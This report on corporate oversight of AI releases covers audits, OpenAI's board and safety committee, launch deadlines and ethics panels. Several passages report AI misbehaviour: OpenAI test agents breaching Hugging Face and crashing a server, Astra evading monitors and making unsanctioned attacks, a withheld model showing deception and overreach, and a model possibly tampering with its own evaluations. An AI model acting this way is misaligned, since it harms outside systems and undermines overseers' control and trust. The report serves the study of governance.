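The auditors could examine the models, the systems around the models, or the way the company makes decisions. In an audit of a model, they would check, for example, whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how it really behaves. This provides the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around a model's safeguards. In an audit of decision-making, they would check who can approve a release, who can override a safety rule and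 whether warnings reach the right person. This costs much less, and the results stay valid for longer because companies seldom change these arrangements.

Audits of the systems around a model cover areas such as access, monitoring and incident response. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 suggests how useful they could be. The company had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring models internally, but when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the monitors that read models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", as it later acknowledged. An auditor could have found the gap by comparing a list of running evaluations with a list of monitored ones. That would have required access and persistence, but no understanding of how the model works.

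Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so three could appear between annual audits. They suggest different schedules for different subjects, with rapid reviews where things change fast. Auditors who can see code and test results reach better conclusions but also add to the risk of a leak. Developers could limit that risk by giving auditors access in tiers, for a fixed period or in a secure room. Outside auditors are more independent than employees but harder to trust with secrets, and the paper favours a mixed team under an internal chief.

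Independence may be the hardest part to achieve at companies still run by their founders. A chief auditor can formally report to the board and still depend on the chief executive's goodwill. OpenAI's history shows what happens when a board and a founder fall out.

### November 2023: a board dismisses its chief executive

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI in 2023, and its members had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

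The two sides still dispute what Altman told the board. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman gave it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey later reported that Altman had told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Toner asked for proof, it turned out the panel had approved only one.

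Bret Taylor, who became chair after Altman's return, answered Toner by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about the safety of products or the pace of development. The firm concluded that the board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct didn't require it.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Directors who can't inspect a model depend on the chief executive's reports, and they can lose confidence in those reports without believing that any particular product is dangerous. A director without technical knowledge can still check some things, such as the panel's approvals that Toner requested.

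The board had an undisputed right to dismiss Altman, but the staff and the largest investor could make the decision unworkable. Anthropic's trustees might face the same resistance if they tried to remove a popular chief executive through their directors. A power to delay one model is narrower and perhaps easier to use, because employees are less likely to resign over a month's delay.

### A committee that can halt a release

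In May 2024 OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2025) describes as overseeing major model releases. Altman was at first a member but had left by that September, when the company said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied that safety concerns had been dealt with. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, became its chair. All four members also sat on the company's main board, so it was unclear how independent they were.

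The committee's power became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose that can also make profits for shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on 20 conditions. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee now belongs to the non-profit and can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release. When the corporation's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, not the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI could have withdrawn the power it gave the committee in 2024 by itself, but it would find it harder to go back on an agreement with two states.

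In May 2026, Kolter testified about how the committee uses its powers, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, in a passage quoted by Not For Private Gain. In many other cases, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed those models. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

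This is sworn evidence that a committee of part-time directors has repeatedly changed when models came out. Other boards may learn more from the informal delays. A director who can't judge a model can still refuse to finish a review until a missing test result arrives, which gives executives who want to launch on time a strong reason to supply it.

But the testimony doesn't establish how much pressure from executives the committee can withstand. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, why or for how long. A three-day delay to a minor model would count the same as a three-month delay to a flagship. Executives might not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

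### The break-in that no release decision could have prevented

OpenAI's best-known safety failure, the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, happened before there was anything to release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing its models' hacking ability, with safeguards reduced to measure the full risk, and that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

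People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. In May, staff noticed that agents meant to be isolated were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, the company's responders connected suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. About a week after the attack, once Hugging Face had made it public, OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible.

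*Not For Private Gain* calls the break-in foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to see afterwards, when the warnings are no longer mixed in with thousands of harmless oddities. The decision to resume is harder to excuse, because the company knew by then that agents had disabled one of its servers.

It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. A committee that reviews a model just before release might never hear about a test in June, so it needs to hear about serious incidents when they happen as well as about launches. At Blue Bell, for example, executives knew about the listeria but directors did not.

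OpenAI then added earlier points at which it could stop a model. In August it paused its largest planned training run of this kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause. It also began requiring a new model to pass an alignment test before employees could use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. Because this is an obvious place for executives under pressure to save money, directors can watch whether its budget is cut.

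Anthropic has had such problems too. Mascellino counts four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, only two of which involved an OpenAI model. More is publicly known about OpenAI's internal decisions, so this record does not show that its rivals make better ones.

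### September 2026: one model released, another withheld

On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not yet list the safeguards a model at the Critical level would need, because the company intended to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without having made that update, and so was improvising safeguards when it needed them. Those safeguards may still be good, but the committee had no rule written in advance to judge them by.

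OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defended the release and reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. It also acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to try. Later that month, the AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The company and the institute tested different things, so both results may be right, but a director who saw only OpenAI's result would have had too favourable a picture.

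Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit and its Safety and Security Committee on 9 September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, which he called subjective estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. Few boards have a director with this much expertise, and his published views give him a reason to ask for delays.

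On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI planned to keep working with the same underlying model and fix these faults in later versions.

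Who made the decision is not publicly known. Jain explained it, but neither Ray nor Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, names a person or committee behind it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes it only to OpenAI. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have recommended a course of action and the company's leadership would have decided. The directors' committee could also have demanded a halt. Christiano had joined that committee less than three weeks earlier, but no published source connects the two events.

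If executives withheld the model on their own initiative, the case shows that they sometimes put safety ahead of a launch, but it isn't evidence of what happens when they want to go ahead. If the committee insisted on withholding it against their wishes, other boards would have their strongest known example of directors stopping a system they could not inspect.

The decision hurt OpenAI. It came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expects sceptics to call the decision a publicity stunt, but thinks it unlikely to have been one because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

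### The critics' case, and what would test it

Jackson credits OpenAI for withholding the model but still finds it "incredibly worrying" that the company could make that choice itself. A developer earns more by having the best model on the market, and a rival can exploit any delay. Jackson wants governments to assess new models and decide which are safe enough to release. The accord that six companies signed the next day took the opposite approach.

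Not For Private Gain accepts that OpenAI's directors should have the power to halt a release, but doubts that they can use it well. The Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors and has no publicly known staff of its own, so it relies on information from the company it is supposed to restrain. When the campaign wrote its report, everyone on the non-profit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Two directors who joined in July run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Taylor testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have meant something narrower than the critics suppose, but his description is hard to reconcile with a non-profit whose committee can halt a release.

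Accounts also conflict over whether OpenAI still has the people meant to supply the evidence. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Keeping or dropping the team's name would not show whether its members still do the work. Directors could settle the matter themselves by checking whether the Safety Advisory Group still receives the reports the team was set up to write, and who writes them.

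Basu cites a more serious allegation, reported by the New York Times, that executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the problem began well before any question could reach the committee, and a stronger power to halt releases would not have solved it.

Outsiders can't resolve most of this because they see few of the decisions. The two formal delays became public only because Musk sued, and the June advice only because a break-in led to an investigation. Lawsuits, leaks and accidents mostly reveal conflicts and failures. If a committee quietly persuades executives to spend another month on tests, the public may never learn of it. Like Aghion and Tirole's count of overruled proposals, even a complete list of the committee's interventions would leave out any model that executives had already dropped.

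OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require an annual public report on its mission. Not For Private Gain calls for the first report to explain when the committee has delayed or halted models, what resources it has, and how it learned of the incidents that led up to the break-in. OpenAI could answer much of this without revealing how its models work. The date on which the committee first heard that agents were exchanging messages would be particularly informative. If the directors heard in May, they had two months in which to ask for the tests to stop, but if they heard only after Hugging Face went public, they had no warning that they needed to use their power to intervene.

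## Deadlines set by others: statistics and case reports

Directors who hear about a problem may still have too little time to deal with it. For example, the supplier of the bank's hardship agent might offer a large discount if the bank signs by the end of the month. This is an external deadline, meaning one set by someone outside the organisation, and it has nothing to do with whether the agent is ready.

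### How a date changes the decision

The executives who proposed the agent would normally have to show that it is ready. When there is a deadline, the launch tends to go ahead unless somebody objects, so a director who wants to wait has to show that something is wrong. That director will probably have less evidence, because staff have shortened the tests to meet the deadline. Waiting another month would also lose the bank a discount of known size, while nobody yet knows what a faulty agent would cost.

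If the agent has a fault that appears at random, on average once in four weeks of testing, the probability of finding it within t weeks is 1 − e^(−t/4), where e is about 2.718. The last column of the table assumes that, before testing, the directors thought there was a 50% chance that the agent had such a fault.

| Weeks of testing | Probability of finding the fault | Probability of a fault if the tests find nothing |
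|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 44% |
| 2 | 39% | 38% |
| 4 | 63% | 27% |
| 8 | 86% | 12% |
| 12 | 95% | 5% |

A week of tests that find no fault lowers the probability of one only from 50% to 44%. An executive can truthfully report "no faults found" after one week or after eight, so directors need to ask how long the tests ran. The formula applies only if the tests can trigger the fault. If the fault affects only letters in Spanish and every test letter is in English, eight weeks of testing will miss it just as one week would.

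### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best statistics on deadlines come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, based largely on the companies' own trials. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies help pay for these reviews, and the FDA aims to decide most applications by a set date. It can approve the drug, refuse it, or ask for more evidence.

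Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn's *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) examined whether these deadlines affected safety. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the researchers had approval times for every new kind of drug the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the law came in, approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. The researchers compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

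| Later safety problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new "black-box" warning, the most severe kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If companies later withdrew 3% of the drugs approved at other times, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that they withdrew about 15% of those approved just before a deadline, though the confidence interval allows anything from 4% to 46%. Withdrawals are rare, so the study is much better evidence that there is a difference than of how large it is.

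FDA staff objected that the data contained errors and that the agency's records did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and colleagues revised their data and replied that the pattern still held. In 2012 Carpenter and three other researchers published a further analysis, which again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines might be shortening the last stage of deliberation. The 2012 analysis supports the earlier result but doesn't independently confirm it, because Carpenter led both studies.

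Other researchers have compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in black-box warnings and concluded that the evidence did not support critics of the law. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) counted withdrawals as well as warnings, and found that the combined rate rose from 21.2 per 100 drugs before the law to 26.7 after it. Neither comparison tests what happens close to a deadline. Both also reflect anything else that changed in those years, such as how readily the FDA issued warnings.

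Reviewers may have approved the most doubtful drugs last, and these might have caused more trouble whenever they were approved. But if slow reviews were only a sign of risky drugs, drugs approved after their deadlines should have done at least as badly, and Carpenter's comparison group included those. Even if doubtful drugs explain part of the result, it is worrying that reviewers who had doubts in the tenth month approved the drug in the eleventh. A bank director might be similarly wary if a question about the agent has been open for weeks and executives declare it settled two days before the discount expires.

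Carpenter and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric Times, argue that the FDA could review drugs just as efficiently by relying more on staffing and less on deadlines. A bank can similarly meet a deadline by hiring more testers, at least for work that several people can do at once.

### Time pressure and machine advice

Deadlines also affect the employees who check a system's output. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 trained pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice, and with and without time pressure. The advice improved their accuracy overall, but in 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been correct. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse, because hurried participants relied more heavily on the bad advice.

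The second result is tentative because the experiment had so few participants. Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles and found that time pressure changed which form of AI help was most useful. They also found that people who generally relied too much on the AI used it differently from the others. Both experiments apply better to the bank's staff than to a board with a month to decide. Staff would normally telephone a borrower about a puzzling refusal, but might skip the call if they had to clear the backlog by Friday.

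### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new trading programme for small investors' orders. Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, changed its software so that its customers could take part from the first day. The US securities regulator, the SEC, set out what went wrong in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

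Knight's new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when the whole order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its computers. In 2005 it moved the part that counted the shares and did not retest the function. Starting on 27 July 2012, staff installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

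When the programme opened, the switch started the old Power Peg function on the eighth server, and the function received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to trades in 397 million shares, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg there too.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC found that a simple second check could have prevented the loss, and that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

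Five months earlier, the chief executive had signed the yearly certificate that the SEC requires. It stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the market access rule, but it should have stated that Knight's controls and procedures complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error, that the chief executive did not notice it, and that he believed he was certifying compliance. It still found the certificate defective, because a firm can have processes without having reasonably designed controls that comply with the rule. Eight senior employees had signed statements to him with a similar error.

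The reviews behind the certificate were a more serious failure than its wording, since correct wording would not have put the code on the eighth server. The reviews listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but nobody considered what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC.

The SEC doesn't blame the deadline. Checking the eighth server would have taken little time, and a firm that did not require such checks could have missed that server in any month. But orders that used the switch did not start arriving until 1 August, so although Knight installed the code in stages, it had no practice running it with real orders before then.

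### TSB: the question the board did not ask

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, still used the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. In 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB and drew up a timetable for moving it to a new version of Sabadell's own system by the end of 2017. TSB could have stayed on Lloyds' systems until 2024. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of TSB's two regulators, criticises TSB for planning backwards from the target date. TSB later acknowledged that it had based the date on "very little information" and used it to make staff and suppliers work faster.

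The work ran late. On 29 September 2017, almost a month before its board approved a new plan, TSB announced that it would move customers in the first quarter of 2018. The new plan relied heavily on testing. The project soon fell behind again, and managers departed from the plan to keep the date.

One especially damaging departure from the plan was the decision to test only one of the new system's two data centres. The centres worked together so that one could take over if the other failed, and TSB had intended to test them together. Its supplier, a Sabadell subsidiary called SABIS, proposed the change, and TSB accepted it a few weeks before the move. Staff took the decision informally, kept no record of it and did not tell the board, because TSB's IT managers regarded it as purely technical. Some of the faults that later locked customers out were in how the two centres were set up to work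 together, so more weeks of testing on one centre could not have found them.

TSB's directors received the last test report on the afternoon before they met on 18 April 2018. They also had a 972-page memo recommending that the bank go ahead with the migration, and they approved the final steps. TSB moved its customers' data that weekend. The data arrived intact, but online banking, telephone lines and branch systems failed. According to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*, up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks, and the failure cost TSB £330 million. Regulators later fined the bank a further £48.65 million, according to Mishcon de Reya (2023).

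TSB's board commissioned an independent review from the law firm Slaughter and May, which found that the directors had asked a number of pertinent questions but had missed some that needed only common sense. They had not asked why TSB expected to be ready only four months later than first planned when parts of the work were as much as seven months behind. The directors could have asked this just by comparing the two delays, even if they might have needed engineers to answer it. The review also found that the system went live with more than 2,000 defects left after testing, and that the board had heard about only 800.

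The directors disputed parts of the review. TSB (2019) replied that they had relied on nine successful rehearsals and earlier stages of the move, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and assurances from executives and suppliers, all of which suggested the bank was ready. Paul Pester, then chief executive, said that neither he nor the board would have gone ahead if they had known about the shortcut in testing.

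This answer is good on the data centres, since nobody had told the board, but weaker on the timetable and the assurances. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that SABIS's letter of readiness, and the suppliers' statements behind it, consisted partly of good intentions and expectations rather than facts about completed work. Under a deadline, it is easy to mistake "we will be ready" for "we are ready", and a director can tell the two apart by asking for the date the work was finished.

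### What failed projects cannot show

Regulators investigated Knight and TSB because they had failed. They don't issue similar reports on firms that rush a launch without a failure. Suppose 100 companies skip a test to meet a date and five have a disaster. Anyone who reads the five official reports will find a skipped test in every one and may conclude that skipping tests usually ends badly, although 95 companies had no trouble. To measure how much skipping the test raises the risk, a researcher would also need the failure rate among companies that ran it.

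Investigators also find it easier to pick out mistakes when they know the outcome. If TSB's move had gone well, its nine rehearsals might be cited as an example of thorough preparation. The drug studies are less prone to this problem because they include drugs that caused no trouble. The two cases are still useful for tracing how a piece of information got lost. The TSB case shows which decision never reached the directors and why.

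### The Pentagon's three days

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, the deadline meant that refusal would have serious consequences. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) dates the start of the dispute to autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Anthropic's Claude models on an internal military platform. Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses, which the appeals court later described as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", but the Pentagon wanted wording that allowed every lawful use.

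In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered such wording for the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's Amodei and gave the company until 27 February to accept it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in either of the two uses, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The dates come from the court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

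According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The company presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also pointed out that the Pentagon was calling Claude a risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

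OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. The agreement allowed all lawful uses but listed limits, including one on mass domestic surveillance. Critics, some of them OpenAI employees, doubted that the wording would enforce those limits. Within days Altman said the company should not have rushed the announcement, which had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the Pentagon then added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

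Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures and, in August, struck them down as "illegal and baseless". In Washington, the federal appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the other case, and on 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By then, the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

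On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has overturned panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided on the request according to the most recent accounts, from late November. Anthropic therefore entered December 2026 having won against one designation and lost against the other, and the Pentagon could still exclude it.

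No board can work out from scratch in three days whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets. Anthropic didn't have to, because its terms already included its limits and the two sides had been arguing about them for months. OpenAI moved faster and had to renegotiate in public, but that doesn't make its decision worse overall, since it kept the customer and later improved the clause.

The Pentagon also had reasons to set a deadline. A military can't plan around a supplier that may refuse a lawful task, and a customer is entitled to an answer. Still, the ban on unrelated business made the cost of refusing much higher than the value of the contract. Directors estimating the cost of a refusal should therefore ask what else the customer controls.

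### Less time to test new models

AI developers also work to deadlines, which often depend on what a rival is about to release. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but said it had not cut corners.

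The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers days to do testing that had previously taken months. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed in its report on Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff, "under time pressure", had used the model to debug the software used to evaluate it. Anthropic noted the risk that a misaligned model could interfere with the tests meant to catch it.

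The first two reports rest largely on unnamed insiders, and calendar time is an imperfect measure of testing. If automation lets a developer run eight times as many useful tests a day, the developer can find as much in one week as it previously could in eight. But this applies only to faults the automated tests look for. Automation helps less with problems that someone notices after weeks of using a model and wondering about an odd answer.

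The US government has tried to secure time for testing before release. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Officials will use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. A developer that stays out may still find it harder to win government contracts.

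Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days, and that the White House dropped that version after the industry complained of overregulation. Testing for 30 days would have a 66% chance of finding the fault in the bank example, and testing for 90 days would have a 96% chance. Officials will measure what a model can do, which may take less time than waiting for a rare fault to appear. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer that has already announced its launch date could shorten its own tests to make time for the government's.

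### When a deadline does good

Delay also harms people, though they are often hard to identify. Before 1992, patients waited longer for drugs that later proved safe and effective. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews under the user-fee law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. The estimates depend on many assumptions, but they are compatible with Carpenter's results, because a deadline can lead to worse decisions in the final weeks and still save lives overall by getting good drugs to patients sooner.

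The bank's borrowers are in a similar position. If the agent would wrongly refuse 300 fewer families a year than staff do, each month of delay means 25 more families wrongly refused relief. An outside deadline can end a delay that suits everyone inside the organization, as when a department keeps asking for one more study because it expects to lose staff. Removing a deadline also has drawbacks. When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, it also postponed the date from which companies must appoint competent people to oversee those systems.

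Testing indefinitely would be a mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent has the fault in the earlier example, that the fault would cost the bank £2 million if it got through, and that each week of delay costs £50,000. The first week of testing saves the bank about £221,000 on average. The sixth saves £63,000, but the seventh saves only £49,000, which is less than it costs. The bank should therefore test for six weeks, and an outside deadline in week ten is harmless if the work starts on time. A deadline in week two would end testing too early, and the directors can use the same figures to decide how large a discount would justify it.

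### Preparing for a date someone else will set

The best time to agree the conditions for a launch is before anybody knows the date. The bank's board could require six weeks of tests, a maximum rate of wrong refusals, and a written explanation from the executive responsible whenever staff drop a planned test. The last condition matters most. TSB had good principles for testing, but its managers departed from them one at a time and nobody assessed the combined effect. The board should be able to change conditions that turn out to be wrong, but only openly and for a reason that would have been convincing without the deadline.

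When directors face a deadline, they can ask who set it and what will happen if they miss it. The consequences are sometimes surprisingly mild. TSB would have gone on paying Lloyds if it had missed its deadline, and in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* the buyer set the only deadline. A supplier that offers the bank a discount until Friday may well offer it again next quarter.

A partial launch lets a company meet the date without exposing every customer. Computer Weekly quotes IBM's account of how another financial company moved to a new core banking system. The company carried out several trial moves, reversed them and fixed what had gone wrong. It then opened the system in stages to project members, other staff, selected groups of customers and finally everyone. TSB had also run a pilot with its staff, but it moved most customers in a single weekend and could hardly reverse the move.

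Starting small doesn't help the bank find a fault sooner, though. If a fault appears once every four weeks when the agent handles every request, it will appear about once every 400 weeks when the agent handles 1% of them. A month with no sign of a fault at 1% is poor evidence for moving to 100%, so the bank should keep testing the agent separately with difficult cases.

Someone also needs the authority to postpone a launch, and everybody involved should know who it is. Nobody at Knight had told staff when to disconnect a failing system, so they tried to repair it while it was losing $10 million a minute. The bank could give the authority to its chief risk officer, who would need to be able to delay the launch by up to a month without the chief executive's consent. The officer's bonus should not depend on the launch date. A company can disappoint its customers at an awkward moment if somebody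 is willing to make the decision, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference. The risk officer will find it easier to order a delay if the board has agreed in advance how much a month's delay may cost.

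## Case reports: outside advisers who set limits

A risk officer who can postpone the bank's launch still has to know what would justify a delay. Somebody must decide how many wrongly refused families would be too many, and executives whose bonuses depend on the agent aren't well placed to do it. Some companies put such questions to external advisers, often a panel. Most of these panels can only advise, and few of their members could inspect the company's systems even if the company allowed it.

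### Which questions need an engineer

Somebody has to test the software to find out whether the agent really sends every refusal to an employee. But knowing how the software works doesn't help anyone decide whether a machine should propose refusals at all, or whether it is fair for one group of borrowers to bear most of the mistakes. A debt counsellor who has seen what families do in the week after a refusal may answer those questions better than an engineer. The counsellor can also help choose the result that would make the bank stop. An engineer can measure a 2% error rate, but has no special authority on whether that rate is safe enough, because that is a moral judgement.

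This division breaks down when advisers accept a false account of what the system does. Suppose executives tell a panel that an employee makes a fresh decision on every refusal the agent proposes, and the panel approves the agent for that reason. If employees actually confirm each refusal within two seconds, the panel has approved a different system from the one in use, even though its members may have reasoned well about fairness.

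The panel can protect itself by listing the facts its approval depends on. Internal audit then checks them, and the approval lapses if any turns out to be false or stops being true. This also covers changes made in good faith, such as a later decision to let the agent refuse small requests without involving an employee.

### Google and SAP: who sits on the panel

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on difficult questions about AI, such as face recognition and fairness. Its members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google planned four meetings that year and a public report on the discussions, but the council could not block anything.

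More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met, so it never gave advice or saw confidential information.

The dispute was about who should judge what is acceptable. Employees objected that Google should not ask someone to advise on fairness if she opposed legal protection for people its products might harm. James replied that Google had given in to people who would not tolerate a different opinion. The panel's eight members couldn't represent everyone who uses Google, and the company had picked them without a process that either side could call fair. These problems would have mattered less on a purely technical panel, because others could have checked the members' work.

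The German software company SAP had set up a quieter arrangement in September 2018, an external panel that began with five members, including the theologian Peter Dabrock, the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum and SAP's former chief executive Henning Kagermann. The panel advises an internal committee of senior managers, which reviews high-risk uses of AI and can turn the panel's advice into company policy. This structure gives the panel people inside the company who have to act on its advice, which outside advisers often lack.

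SAP has published its AI principles but little about what the panel advised in particular cases or what it was allowed to see. The panel may have survived because it works well, or because it has never asked SAP to do anything the company didn't want to do.

### Axon: the same board, followed and then bypassed

Axon makes Taser stun guns and many of the body cameras American police wear. In 2018 it formed an AI ethics board with former police chiefs, computer scientists, lawyers and advocates for heavily policed communities. Axon briefed the board on products it was considering. The board could publish reports but could not veto a product.

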